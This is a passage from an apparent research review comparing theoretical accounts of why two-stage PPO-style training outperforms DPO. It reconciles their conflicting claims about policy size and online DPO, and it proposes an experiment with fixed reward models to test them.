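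Nika et al. and Swamy et al. also agree that two-stage training should have a larger advantage in tasks with many steps, such as long conversations or work with software tools, but neither paper tests this.

The clearest conflict is about policy size. In Nika and colleagues' formulas, enlarging the policy hurts DPO because a more complex policy needs more data, while in Shi and colleagues' table it helps DPO because a larger policy can represent more. Both can be right, because the first analysis treats data as the limiting factor and the second assumes unlimited data. A developer with few preference pairs and an already capable policy is closer to the first case, and one with many pairs and a small policy is closer to the second.

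Tang and colleagues' scaling experiment fits the second case slightly better, because the gap between online and offline training shrank slowly as they enlarged the policy while keeping the preference model fixed. But they used IPO rather than DPO and PPO, and their larger policies trained on fewer pairs.

The theories also seem to conflict on online DPO, mostly because they define it differently. Shi and colleagues assume that online DPO uses fresh labels that reflect the true preferences. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, a learned reward model supplies the labels, which makes online DPO a form of two-stage training. Most published online and iterative DPO runs also use a learned reward model for labels, so Shi and colleagues' proof that online DPO cannot always catch up does not directly apply to them.

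Swamy and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote the coverage paper, doubt that coverage explains the whole gap. They point out that HyPO did not catch up with PPO, that SimPO does well on some benchmarks without a reference model, and that their own online and offline runs differed despite using the same KL regularisation.

None of the four papers trains both DPO and PPO at several policy sizes with a fixed reward model. Doing so with a small and a large set of preference pairs would directly test the conflict over policy size. If data are the bottleneck, PPO's lead should grow with policy size when pairs are scarce. If the policy's capacity is the bottleneck, PPO's lead should shrink as the policy grows when pairs are plentiful, and DPO might overtake it.
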